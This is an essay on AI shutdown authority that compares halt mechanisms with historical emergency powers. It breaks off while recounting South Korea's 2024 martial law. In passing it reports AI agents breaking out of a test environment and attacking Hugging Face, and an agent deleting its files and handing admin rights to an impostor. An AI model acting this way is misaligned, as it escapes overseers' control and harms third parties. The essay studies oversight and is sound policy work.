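# Who should hold authority to shut down advanced AI, and under what checks

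## What a shutdown order is and what has to be decided

A shutdown order, or halt order, is a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or stop an AI system. Halting authority is the legal or contractual power to issue one. Both terms matter most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents companies build on them to carry out tasks with little human involvement.

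A shutdown decision might begin with a report that a company's model, which serves hundreds of millions of people, may be dangerous, because somebody has found a way around its safeguards or because it has started to act against its operator's instructions. The report is incomplete. Proper tests would take days, and any harm could come within hours. Someone has to decide whether to stop the model, and few laws specify who.

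Something close to this happened in June 2026, when a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models within the day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the evidence justified recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Members of Congress have since proposed statutory "kill switches". *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that nobody has settled who would operate the switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. It also cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted a pause in AI development.

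### What there is to stop

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Running a model is called inference, and every answer to a user and every step an agent takes requires inference on some server.

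If one company holds the only copy of the weights and controls the servers, stopping the model is physically easy. Peter Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer considers doing this globally almost impossible. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An order to such a developer stops only its own copies.

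In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) separates an AI agent's model from the program around it. When asked to send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Because this program is ordinary software, an operator can stop it by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This does not undo messages already sent or payments already made. An agent could be stopped at several points, from the model down to the power supply, and different firms control them.

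### The range of halts

Operators have many more options than the on and off suggested by the phrase "kill switch". *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for handling incidents at AI companies, sorts them into limits on who may use a model, how often, with which capabilities and for which purposes, followed by full shutdown.

The mildest measure is for the operator to slow the service by capping how many prompts users can submit, or how many calls the model can make to other software, in a given time. *Deployment Corrections* gives a hypothetical example in which a company raises its hourly prompt limit, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilize a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

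An operator can also block particular accounts or allow only approved ones. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a more selective commercial tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. An operator can instead disable a capability, which keeps everyone connected but to a weaker system. For example, it can filter out code that looks malicious or remove the model's access to the web.

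Suspending the model means withdrawing it from customers, perhaps moving them to an earlier version. Stopping all inference goes further, since a developer can close a model to the public and keep running it in-house. In July 2026, for example, as Perez recounts, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cutting off OpenAI's customers would not have stopped those agents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, lists stopping inference and ending user access as separate capabilities that developers must maintain. The only step beyond stopping inference is deleting the weights.

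Narrow halts are easier to order early because they spare people who have done nothing wrong. But they depend on the operator being able to tell dangerous use from other use. In a second hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections*, attackers learn to write prompts that defeat a model's filters. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but realizes that the attackers could hack into those accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

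### Reversible halts and destruction

A reversible halt preserves the model so that it can run again. If the weights are deleted and a court later finds the order mistaken, the developer has to train the model again. Deletion also destroys evidence. The House of Representatives' bill would require a company under a halt order to preserve both the weights and the telemetry, the records of what the system did. Perez warns that even cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

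At least one developer already preserves the models it retires in the ordinary way. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least the lifetime of the company, so that it could make them available again. Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks the promise was a mistake. If Anthropic had to shut down a severely dangerous AI, he argues, keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy them out. A reader replied that the company could keep such weights offline in isolation, as laboratories keep smallpox.

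The reply covers theft over a network, but not an insider, or a later management or government that wants the model back. Häggström's argument also has a gap, because deletion removes a danger only if every copy is deleted. Destroying a model therefore calls for stronger evidence than suspending it, both of the danger and of where the copies are.

A shutdown is reversible in the sense that the model can be switched back on, but doing so does not undo any harm the shutdown caused. According to *Deployment Corrections*, a shutdown can break the applications that customers have built, and in some industries that could mean loss of life.

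### Deployment, release and training

Stopping a model in use, keeping a finished model off the market, and interrupting the training of a new one are different actions. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly divide the powers governments may need into restrictions on training, on inference (running a trained model), and on post-training (adapting a model after most of its training is done). They argue that once a dangerous system exists, authorities have to concentrate on inference, and limits on training matter less.

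Blocking a release disrupts users the least. Perez describes how OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request. Customers had to wait but lost nothing they already relied on. Dependence builds up after release. *Deployment Corrections* notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. The paper warns that companies may be more hesitant to withdraw a model once other firms have built it into their products.

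Pauses in development can also be partial, so a report that a company has "paused" a model can mean much less than a halt. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. Perez observes that development continued.

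### Six points to settle

Anyone designing a way to stop a dangerous activity, such as running a reactor, an airline's fleet or an AI model, has to answer the same six questions. Perez offers a related scheme with four dimensions. Technical affordances are what an operator is physically able to stop, where, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority covers who may stop what, under which conditions, and how others can contest the decision. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that is enough to justify a stop, and epistemic standing determines whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or disputing one.

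| Point | What has to be settled | Perez's dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Which person or body may issue the order | Interruption authority |
| Trigger | What event or evidence must exist first, and who may supply it | Epistemic triggers, epistemic standing |
| Execution | Who carries out the order, by what means, and who confirms that the system has stopped | Technical affordances |
| Duration | When the order lapses and who may renew it | None of its own |
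| Review | Who can overturn the order, how fast, and whether it stays in force meanwhile | Interruption authority, epistemic standing |
| Restart | What the developer must show, and to whom, before the system runs again | None of its own |

Some systems need only simple shutdown arrangements. An escalator has a red button that anyone present may press, the hazard is in plain view, and a layperson knows enough to act. With AI agents, it is harder to decide who should have standing to order a shutdown. A bank or hospital may notice a model's failures before its developer does. Perez finds that the EU's AI Act then requires it to suspend its own use and notify others, but gives it no say in whether the model keeps running elsewhere.

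The four dimensions don't cover how long a shutdown lasts or how service restarts, but Perez addresses both in his proposals for reform. He argues that an emergency order should state its reasons, specify the conditions for resuming service and who may certify them, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. He surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence. Without a restart condition, a temporary order can become permanent through inaction.

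### Two errors and deliberate abuse

Whoever holds the power to order a shutdown may fail to stop a dangerous system or may stop a safe one. Escalators pose both risks. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its stop buttons because it worried that pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled someone.

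Making a stop easier to order reduces the first error and increases the second. Better evidence would reduce both, but it takes time to gather, and Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to decide before they have all the information. A mistaken order does less harm if it is narrow, reversible and short, so the holder can reasonably act on weaker evidence in those cases.

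People may not stop even when they have a clear duty to. Perez cites aviation research finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, even though they are supposed to abandon them. AI companies also have commercial reasons to hesitate. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives discourage using a kill switch even where building one would be trivial.

Deliberate abuse is a separate danger that better evidence would not prevent. An official might halt a safe model to punish its developer or favor a competitor. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that a US federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic to be likely unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. That case concerned government purchasing and the finding was not a final ruling, but the power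 to halt models would give a hostile official a far stronger tool. Outsiders can abuse a stop mechanism too. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### One holder, any holder or several together

The way an arrangement divides authority affects which of these dangers it guards against. Under a single-holder rule, one office can issue a halt order alone. Under the House of Representatives' bill, for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult two other officials but would not need their consent. A single office can act quickly, and it is clear whom to blame, but the decision depends entirely on that office's judgment and honesty.

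An any-one rule lets any one of several holders stop the system without the others. The campaign group ControlAI argues for something like it in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. It says governments should have switches as well as companies, because a company that spots a serious problem in a rival's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. Under the rule, the system can still be stopped if one holder is asleep, mistaken or unwilling to lose revenue. But the rule also lets the most nervous or least scrupulous holder stop a safe system, and every additional holder is another person an impostor could imitate.

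A joint-consent rule requires a set number of holders of shutdown authority to agree before a halt takes effect, so one official with a grudge can't act alone. Agreement takes time, however, and if the rule requires everyone to agree, a single holder who profits from the system can keep it running. The rule for restarting can differ from the rule for stopping. For example, any one of three bodies might be able to suspend a model, while two of them must agree before it returns to service.

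An any-one rule works only if each holder can stop the whole system, which is often not the case with agents. Perez finds that the developer, the company deploying the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of such a system. Even if each has a switch, the agent may not stop until they act together, which in effect puts them under a joint-consent rule that nobody chose.

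## Emergency powers in constitutions: Rome, Weimar and the escalating vote

Constitution writers faced a version of the shutdown problem long before AI. In a crisis, somebody may need unusual powers at once and may be slow to give them back. The Roman dictatorship and Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution both granted such powers, but they differed in whether the same office could declare the emergency and use the powers.

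### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic split the job of creating an emergency ruler among several people. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, describes the procedure, drawing on the political scientist Clinton Rossiter. The Senate recognized the crisis and proposed that the two consuls, the Republic's chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consuls made the appointment jointly or drew lots to decide which of them would make it. Because a consul could not appoint himself, declaring an emergency meant giving up power, and Ackerman argues that this gave the consuls every reason to resist unless the need was real.

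A Roman dictator took office for a stated task, usually to fight a war or put down unrest, and by custom resigned when he had finished it. His term could last no longer than six months and could not be renewed. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a surrounded army and gave up the office after about two weeks. A dictator had the power of life and death, but he could not judge civil suits or start an offensive war, and he depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom overstayed or used his powers to name another dictator after him.

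That record ends before the Republic's last century. In 82 BC Sulla took Rome with an army, revived the dictatorship and accepted no time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The six-month rule had held only while the Senate and consuls were strong enough to enforce it.

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) sets out a principle from this tradition, that whoever declares an emergency should not wield the emergency power. An official who stands to gain power from a declaration has a motive to find an emergency, and later to find that it is not over. Separating the two roles slows the response, because two bodies have to act before anything happens.

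### Article 48

The Weimar constitution of 1919 let the president both judge whether a situation was serious enough for emergency powers and use those powers. Under Article 48, he could take whatever measures he thought necessary when public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could call in the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression and freedom of assembly.

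The chancellor had to countersign the president's emergency measures. The president also had to report them to the Reichstag, the elected chamber of parliament, and withdraw any it voted down. But the president appointed the chancellor, and another article of the constitution let him dissolve the Reichstag.

President Paul von Hindenburg used these powers together in July 1930. The Reichstag had rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to balance the budget, so Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree. On July 18, the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and reissued the measures soon afterward. In the September election, the Nazi Party increased its seats from 12 to 107.

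Brüning then governed without a majority, and decrees gradually replaced legislation. Hindenburg issued five in 1930, 44 in 1931 and at least 60 in 1932, when the Reichstag passed only five laws. The Social Democrats could have helped vote the decrees down, but they feared another election and a government further to the right. In July 1932 Hindenburg used Article 48 again to remove the government of Prussia, the largest German state, and put Chancellor Franz von Papen in charge of it.

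On February 28, 1933, the day after an arson attack on the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree for his new chancellor, Adolf Hitler, that suspended the seven rights "until further notice". The police used it to jail political opponents without trial, and it stayed in force until 1945. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, had a different legal basis. But by the time the Reichstag voted on it, the police had used the February decree to arrest Communist deputies or drive them into hiding.

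Separating the two roles would have made the decrees of 1930 harder to issue, and a time limit would have mattered at least as much. Under Article 48, a measure remained in force until a majority of the Reichstag voted against it, even if legislators were too divided or frightened to do so, or had been dismissed.

### Ackerman's escalating vote

Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, designed his scheme after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with mass detention of terrorism suspects in mind. He finds the Roman model clever but impractical. Modern voters choose experienced politicians to lead them, he argues, and it would be odd to replace a Winston Churchill with a temporary dictator in the worst of a crisis. He therefore leaves emergency powers with the ordinary executive and lets the legislature control how long they last.

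Under Ackerman's proposal, an emergency could begin only after an actual attack that killed many civilians and threatened to be followed by others. The executive could then act alone for a week if the legislature was in session, or for at most two weeks if it was not. After that, the emergency would end unless a majority of the legislature approved it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Ackerman calls this rising threshold a "supermajoritarian escalator".

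Suppose the government holds 55 seats in a 100-seat chamber and the opposition holds 45. Everyone votes, and each approval lasts two months.

| Vote | When | Votes needed | Votes that defeat it | Opposition votes the government must win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | End of week 1 | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| First renewal | About month 2 | 60 | 41 | 5 |
| Second renewal | About month 4 | 70 | 31 | 15 |
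| Third and later renewals | About month 6, then every two months | 80 | 21 | 25 |

The government can start the emergency alone, but to continue it past the sixth month it has to persuade more than half of the opposition. This third renewal needs 80 of 100 votes, so the emergency ends if 79 members vote for it and 21 against. The government could not avoid this by declaring a new emergency the next day, because Ackerman would lower the threshold as slowly as it rose. A new declaration would need 80 votes for two months, then 70, then 60, and then a simple majority.

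He gives several reasons for the rising threshold. Detention does more damage the longer it lasts, so continuing it should take more agreement. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use the powers with restraint. And a legislator who votes yes twice, while the public is frightened, can vote no the third time without looking weak.

A rising threshold is also more flexible than a fixed end date. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60, after which the emergency must end even if the crisis continues. Ackerman calls such a gap between law and reality an invitation to lawlessness. South Africa's simpler version of the rising threshold requires a simple majority at first and 60 percent for later renewals of up to three months. But when Ackerman was writing, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent,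 and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. With a 70 percent threshold, it would have needed 14 more votes.

Because the executive would need its opponents' votes, it would be tempted to hide its mistakes from them. Ackerman therefore gives opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The governing party would choose each chair from three names offered by the opposition. The executive would have to give these committees all its documents immediately. Before every renewal vote, the committees would report to the legislature, in secret session if necessary, and decide how much to make public. Once the emergency ended, an inquiry led by the opposition would have a year to publish its findings.

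Ackerman would compensate everyone wrongly detained, arguing that a state that pays for land it takes to build a highway should also pay innocent people for the months they spend in detention. The money would come from the emergency administration's own budget, so the security services would have a reason to identify mistaken detentions quickly. After 45 or 60 days, prosecutors would have to show a judge hard evidence or release the detainee.

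Courts would mostly stay out of the decision to declare an emergency, but they would step in if the executive continued the emergency after losing a vote. Ackerman thinks they would then be in a strong position, because anyone can understand that 75 votes are fewer than 80. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he explained that he does not insist on the exact numbers.

### Whether law can bind an emergency

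*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides thinkers into legalists, who want the law to govern the response to a crisis, and extralegalists, who think a serious crisis requires action outside it. Ackerman is a legalist, and the German jurist Carl Schmitt is the best-known opponent of legalism.

Schmitt wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He meant that no law can list in advance what will count as an emergency or what it will take to end one, so somebody must decide without legal guidance, and that person holds the real power in the state. Schmitt favored a broad reading of Article 48, defended the takeover of Prussia in court in 1932 and joined the Nazi Party the following year.

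Ackerman answers that Schmitt reasons from threats to a state's existence, and that terrorism does not threaten the existence of an established democracy. A more general reply is that even if Schmitt is right that the law cannot define every emergency, it can still specify who decides and for how long. The Romans did this without defining a crisis.

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, also expects officials to break the law in extreme cases, but wants them to answer for it. Legal prohibitions would stay absolute. An official who believed that only breaking one could avert a disaster would break it, say so publicly, and wait for the public or its representatives to ratify or punish the act.

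Gross's best example is George Little, a US naval captain who seized a Danish ship during the undeclared naval war with France around 1800. Congress had authorized the capture of ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them, as this one was. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little liable for damages. Congress later reimbursed him, but the seizure remained illegal, and Little could not have known beforehand that he would be repaid. Gross relies on that uncertainty to make officials think hard before breaking the law.

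Ackerman fears that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue during a panic will stoke the panic and keep breaking the law. Gross thinks that bending the law is more dangerous, because emergency measures and the court rulings that approve them tend to outlast the crisis. Both fears are reasonable, and Little's case gives only limited reassurance, because a court could fine one captain much more easily than it could punish a president with an army and a popular majority behind him.

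Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, point out that a crisis can do good by letting a government change policies that had been stuck. Their main argument, made earlier in *Accommodating Emergencies*, is that legislatures and courts do defer to the executive in emergencies, and should. They reason that the executive has the intelligence reports and can act within hours, so scrutiny by slower and less informed judges and legislators would delay the response without improving it. They also doubt that panic usually drives emergency policy, or that governments keep their emergency powers for good.

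History partly supports their factual claims. In *Korematsu* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, and Gross agrees that judges seldom obstruct an executive. There are exceptions. In December 2024, for example, South Korean legislators voted down a declaration of martial law within hours.

In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) concedes to other critics that Congress usually rallies behind the president at first. He therefore argues that legislators should write the rules during a calm period and make emergency powers end by default. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency continues even if Congress never holds the reviews the law requires. With Ackerman's escalating vote, it would end unless Congress voted to extend it, so the president would have to ask for a vote.

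### Tribe and Gudridge's objections

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticize Ackerman for the opposite reason. They trust ordinary constitutional law, with its accumulated rights and precedents, and think that suspending it even briefly would lose more than it gained.

They also think the scheme would do little to prevent attacks. It gives the government sweeping power for a few months, but prevention mostly takes narrow powers used all the time, for dull work such as translating and collating intelligence. If wider surveillance or detention does help, the government needs it more before an attack than after, but Ackerman's rule would withhold it until an attack had happened.

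They also do not expect emergencies to stay exceptional. If an attack came every five years and each emergency lasted six months, a country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. Politicians would struggle to tell the families of a dozen people killed in a shopping mall that the attack was too small to count as an emergency. Because the law would have to state the dates of the votes, attackers would know exactly how long to wait.

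Tribe and Gudridge also doubt the voting mechanism. Research on group decisions suggests that people who mostly agree can push one another toward extremes, so repeated votes might draw doubters into the majority. Ackerman replies that this research concerns jurors, who are novices, while politicians constantly hear competing arguments. He adds that nobody wants to abolish the two-thirds vote for overriding a presidential veto on the ground that it inflames passions.

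He defends the strict trigger by pointing to Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister who declared an emergency in 1975 after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing. He argues that security services always have some alarming secret report to offer, but no politician can fake a major attack. The objection about the timetable is harder to answer, because attackers can also read any time limit that legislators can enforce.

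### What carries over to AI

Ferejohn and Pasquino's principle is easy to apply to AI: one body would find that a model is dangerous, and another would order the halt. The House of Representatives' bill would instead leave the decision to one official, although a halt order gives its holder far less power than Article 48 gave Hindenburg. Ackerman's committees would also be useful, because the evidence for a halt may be classified or a company secret, and the opposition legislators on them could check whether it existed.

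Compensation is harder. The revenue a developer loses while a widely used model is off could exceed a regulator's whole budget. A regulator that had to cover that loss would hesitate even when the danger was real.

Ackerman's trigger suits AI poorly because it would rule out any halt until after a catastrophe. Tribe and Gudridge's point about September 10 is stronger for AI than it was for terrorism, since operators can test a model before it has hurt anyone. But relaxing the trigger would again allow a halt based on a secret report that outsiders can't check.

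The arguments for acting without legal limits are also weaker for AI. Posner and Vermeule defend deference to the executive by arguing that it knows more than its critics, but the developer usually knows most about an AI model. Gross's approach is less practical here. Captain Little had a warship, but an official who wants to stop a model needs a developer or cloud company to do it, and the company's lawyers may well refuse an order that the official admits is illegal.

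### When a halt order lapses

Ackerman's escalating vote rests on the assumption that letting emergency powers lapse is safe, since the police then go back to their ordinary powers and innocent detainees go home. That assumption may not hold for an order to halt an AI model, because a possibly dangerous system starts running again when the order lapses.

Suppose the 100-seat chamber is voting on a model that has been off for six months, and investigators still cannot tell whether it is safe. If 79 members vote to keep it off and 21 vote to let it run, the model is switched back on. In Ackerman's setting, those 21 members would be protecting people the state had locked up without proof, but here they would be exposing everyone to a risk that nobody has measured. The case for raising the threshold over time also fails, because it depends on detention harming a prisoner more the longer it lasts,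 and a model does not become safer by staying off longer.

The developer would also know the date of the vote. If it expected to have its model back by then, it could delay testing and wait, much as Tribe and Gudridge's attackers would. Reversing the vote, so that a restart needed 80 votes, would instead let 21 nervous or hostile members keep a safe model off.

The alternative is to keep the model off until the developer satisfies a named body that it can run safely, which is roughly how aviation regulators treat a grounded aircraft. The developer then gains nothing by waiting and has good reason to cooperate. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless in every use, so the regulator can always ask for one more test. An official who halted a model out of spite would not have to renew the halt or defend it again. Even if the developer kept the weights, newer models might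 overtake the halted one before it returned.

An order that lapses therefore favors the error of running a dangerous system, and a requirement of proof favors the error of keeping a safe one off. Which error is worse depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the harm if a dangerous model runs, and *C* the cost of keeping a safe one off. Keeping it off is the better choice when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when

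*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

A halt is justified at any probability above 1 percent if the harm would be 99 times the cost, and above 50 percent if the two are equal. Lapse suits a model that might help people commit minor fraud, while proof suits suspected loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its operator did not intend and cannot readily correct. Officials may have no good estimate of *p*, particularly if testing has stalled, and the uncertainty then counts against whoever bears the burden of proof.

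Ackerman's proposal for detainees suggests a way to combine the two. When the emergency ends, those against whom prosecutors have hard evidence stay in custody under ordinary criminal law, and the rest go free. The emergency power can lapse because a slower legal process is ready to take over.

An AI law could work the same way. The emergency order would expire after a few weeks, but before then the authority could ask a court or regulator to replace it with an ordinary restriction, supported by evidence that the developer could challenge. If the evidence was strong, the model would stay off until the developer met written restart conditions, like those Perez recommends. If it was weaker, the court could let the model return to approved customers only. If the authority had no case, the model would return. Legislators would have to decide in advance whether the model stays on or off when a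 danger takes longer to investigate than the order lasts.

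## Legislative checks in use: the US National Emergencies Act and South Korea in 2024

A legislature can control an emergency power by voting to end it, or the power can lapse unless legislators vote to extend it, as under Ackerman's escalating vote. The United States and South Korea both use the first method. The US Congress has never ended an emergency over a president's veto, but South Korea's National Assembly forced an end to martial law about six hours after it was declared in December 2024.

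### How the US law was meant to work

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after finding that presidents had declared emergencies and never ended them. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in force, Becky Little writes for History.com: Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, Harry Truman's from the Korean War and two of Richard Nixon's. The Act ended all four and set rules for new ones.

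A US president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it, and must name the statutes he intends to use. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it.

The stronger safeguard was Congress's power to vote to end an emergency. Senator Frank Church, quoted in LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976*, explained that the emergency statutes would stay "on the shelf" for a future crisis, but Congress could end any declaration by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needed a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature.

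The Supreme Court removed this safeguard in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country. The House of Representatives, acting alone, then voted to deport him under a statute that let either chamber veto such decisions. The Court held the veto unconstitutional because a measure that changes someone's legal rights must pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or reject. The same reasoning ruled out the concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president.

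In 1985 Congress amended the Act so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, up from 51 and 218, so a president can keep one going with the support of 34 senators. The Niskanen Center, a policy institute, describes the change as "effectively neutering" Congress's ability to push back.

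Congress can always repeal a president's powers by passing a law, so the amended vote gave it no new authority. Congress did keep a faster procedure for ending an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that the Act limits debate and lets a simple majority bring a termination resolution to a final vote in each chamber. The president's allies can't block the resolution in committee, but they can still defeat it by sustaining his veto.

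### The border emergency

Congress first used the shortcut in 2019. President Donald Trump had asked for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress had given him $1.375 billion for barriers. On February 15 he declared a national emergency, which let him redirect money from military construction projects.

The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. The Act allows a new attempt every six months, so in September the Senate passed a second resolution by 54 to 41, and the House passed it by 236 to 174. Trump vetoed that too, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him.

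The emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it when he took office in January 2021. Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a list kept by a legal institute at New York University. Of the 91 declarations on the list, Congress ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden signed that resolution but had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

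Presidents mostly restrained themselves before 2019. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that, apart from economic sanctions, they had issued only five declarations under the Act, all in response to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks or Hurricane Katrina. The border emergency was the first serious test of Congress's power to end an emergency by vote, and the vote did not end it.

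### Fifty-one emergencies

The one-year limit has worked little better, because a president can renew an emergency by issuing a short notice. The Brennan Center counted 51 emergencies in force on November 5, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). There were 34 in 2019. The oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared on November 14, 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, is still in force, although the hostages came home in January 1981.

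In September 2026, Trump renewed the national emergency declared after September 11 for the 25th consecutive year (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). Emergencies sometimes expire by accident. The Brennan Center notes that a second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

Each declaration gives the president access to powers in other statutes. The Brennan Center counts more than 130 such provisions, some of them covering communications infrastructure, bank accounts and domestic transportation. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that nearly 100 have no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself. For example, a president can waive the Defense Production Act's limits on his power to direct investment in domestic industry during any national emergency. Trump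 did this under an energy emergency that he declared in January 2025 and extended a year later without further explanation.

Courts often decline to review an emergency declaration because they consider it a political question. In practice, then, the president can trigger these powers just by declaring an emergency.

### Economic powers and the tariff ruling

Most of the emergencies in force rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, a president may regulate, block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents mainly use the act to freeze assets and impose sanctions.

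Presidents have also applied the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to software. In August 2020, Trump used a national emergency over technology supply chains to order bans on the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, but federal judges suspended both bans before they took effect. In 2023, Biden used an emergency over cyberattacks to order rules that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers training powerful AI models. Trump revoked that order in 2025. Because IEEPA requires a foreign interest, it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from serving American users. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was based on export-control law instead.

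In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the majority held that IEEPA's power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The ruling left IEEPA's sanctions powers in place and did not depend on whether the emergencies were real.

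The ruling came about a year after the first of these tariffs. By then the government had collected over $130 billion, and within hours of the ruling it imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law, part of the Trade Act of 1974, does set a deadline, ending the tariffs after 150 days unless Congress extends them. A developer contesting a halt order could not wait a year for a ruling, since its customers would have moved to other models by then.

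### Proposals to make emergencies expire

Many reformers want a similar deadline for all national emergencies. The Brennan Center would end each one after 30 days unless Congress approved it. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many emergency powers "near-blank checks". They would let a declaration last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and require new legislation to continue it. Somin would also end actions under IEEPA after 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and let courts examine whether the threat is unusual and extraordinary.

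Any of these rules would require a president to win majorities in both chambers to continue an emergency, whereas now he needs only enough allies to sustain a veto. The idea has had support in both parties. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that a 2019 bill requiring congressional approval had 18 Republican cosponsors in the Senate and cleared a committee there by voice vote. But the bill exempted emergencies under IEEPA, which made up all but three of the 34 then in force.

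A practical argument for the exemption is that, without it, Congress would have to vote almost every week to approve each of today's 51 emergencies once a year. A foreign government under sanctions could hope that one of those votes failed. Legislators might avoid the work by approving the whole list at once, which would make the check a formality again.

Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his emergency powers. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority to fix the Act, just as it does to end an emergency. Diamond therefore wants judges to examine more closely whether an emergency is a pretext, by holding evidentiary hearings and letting challengers obtain more of the government's documents.

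### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. He accused the opposition, which held 192 of the National Assembly's 300 seats, of paralyzing the state by cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the press under military control.

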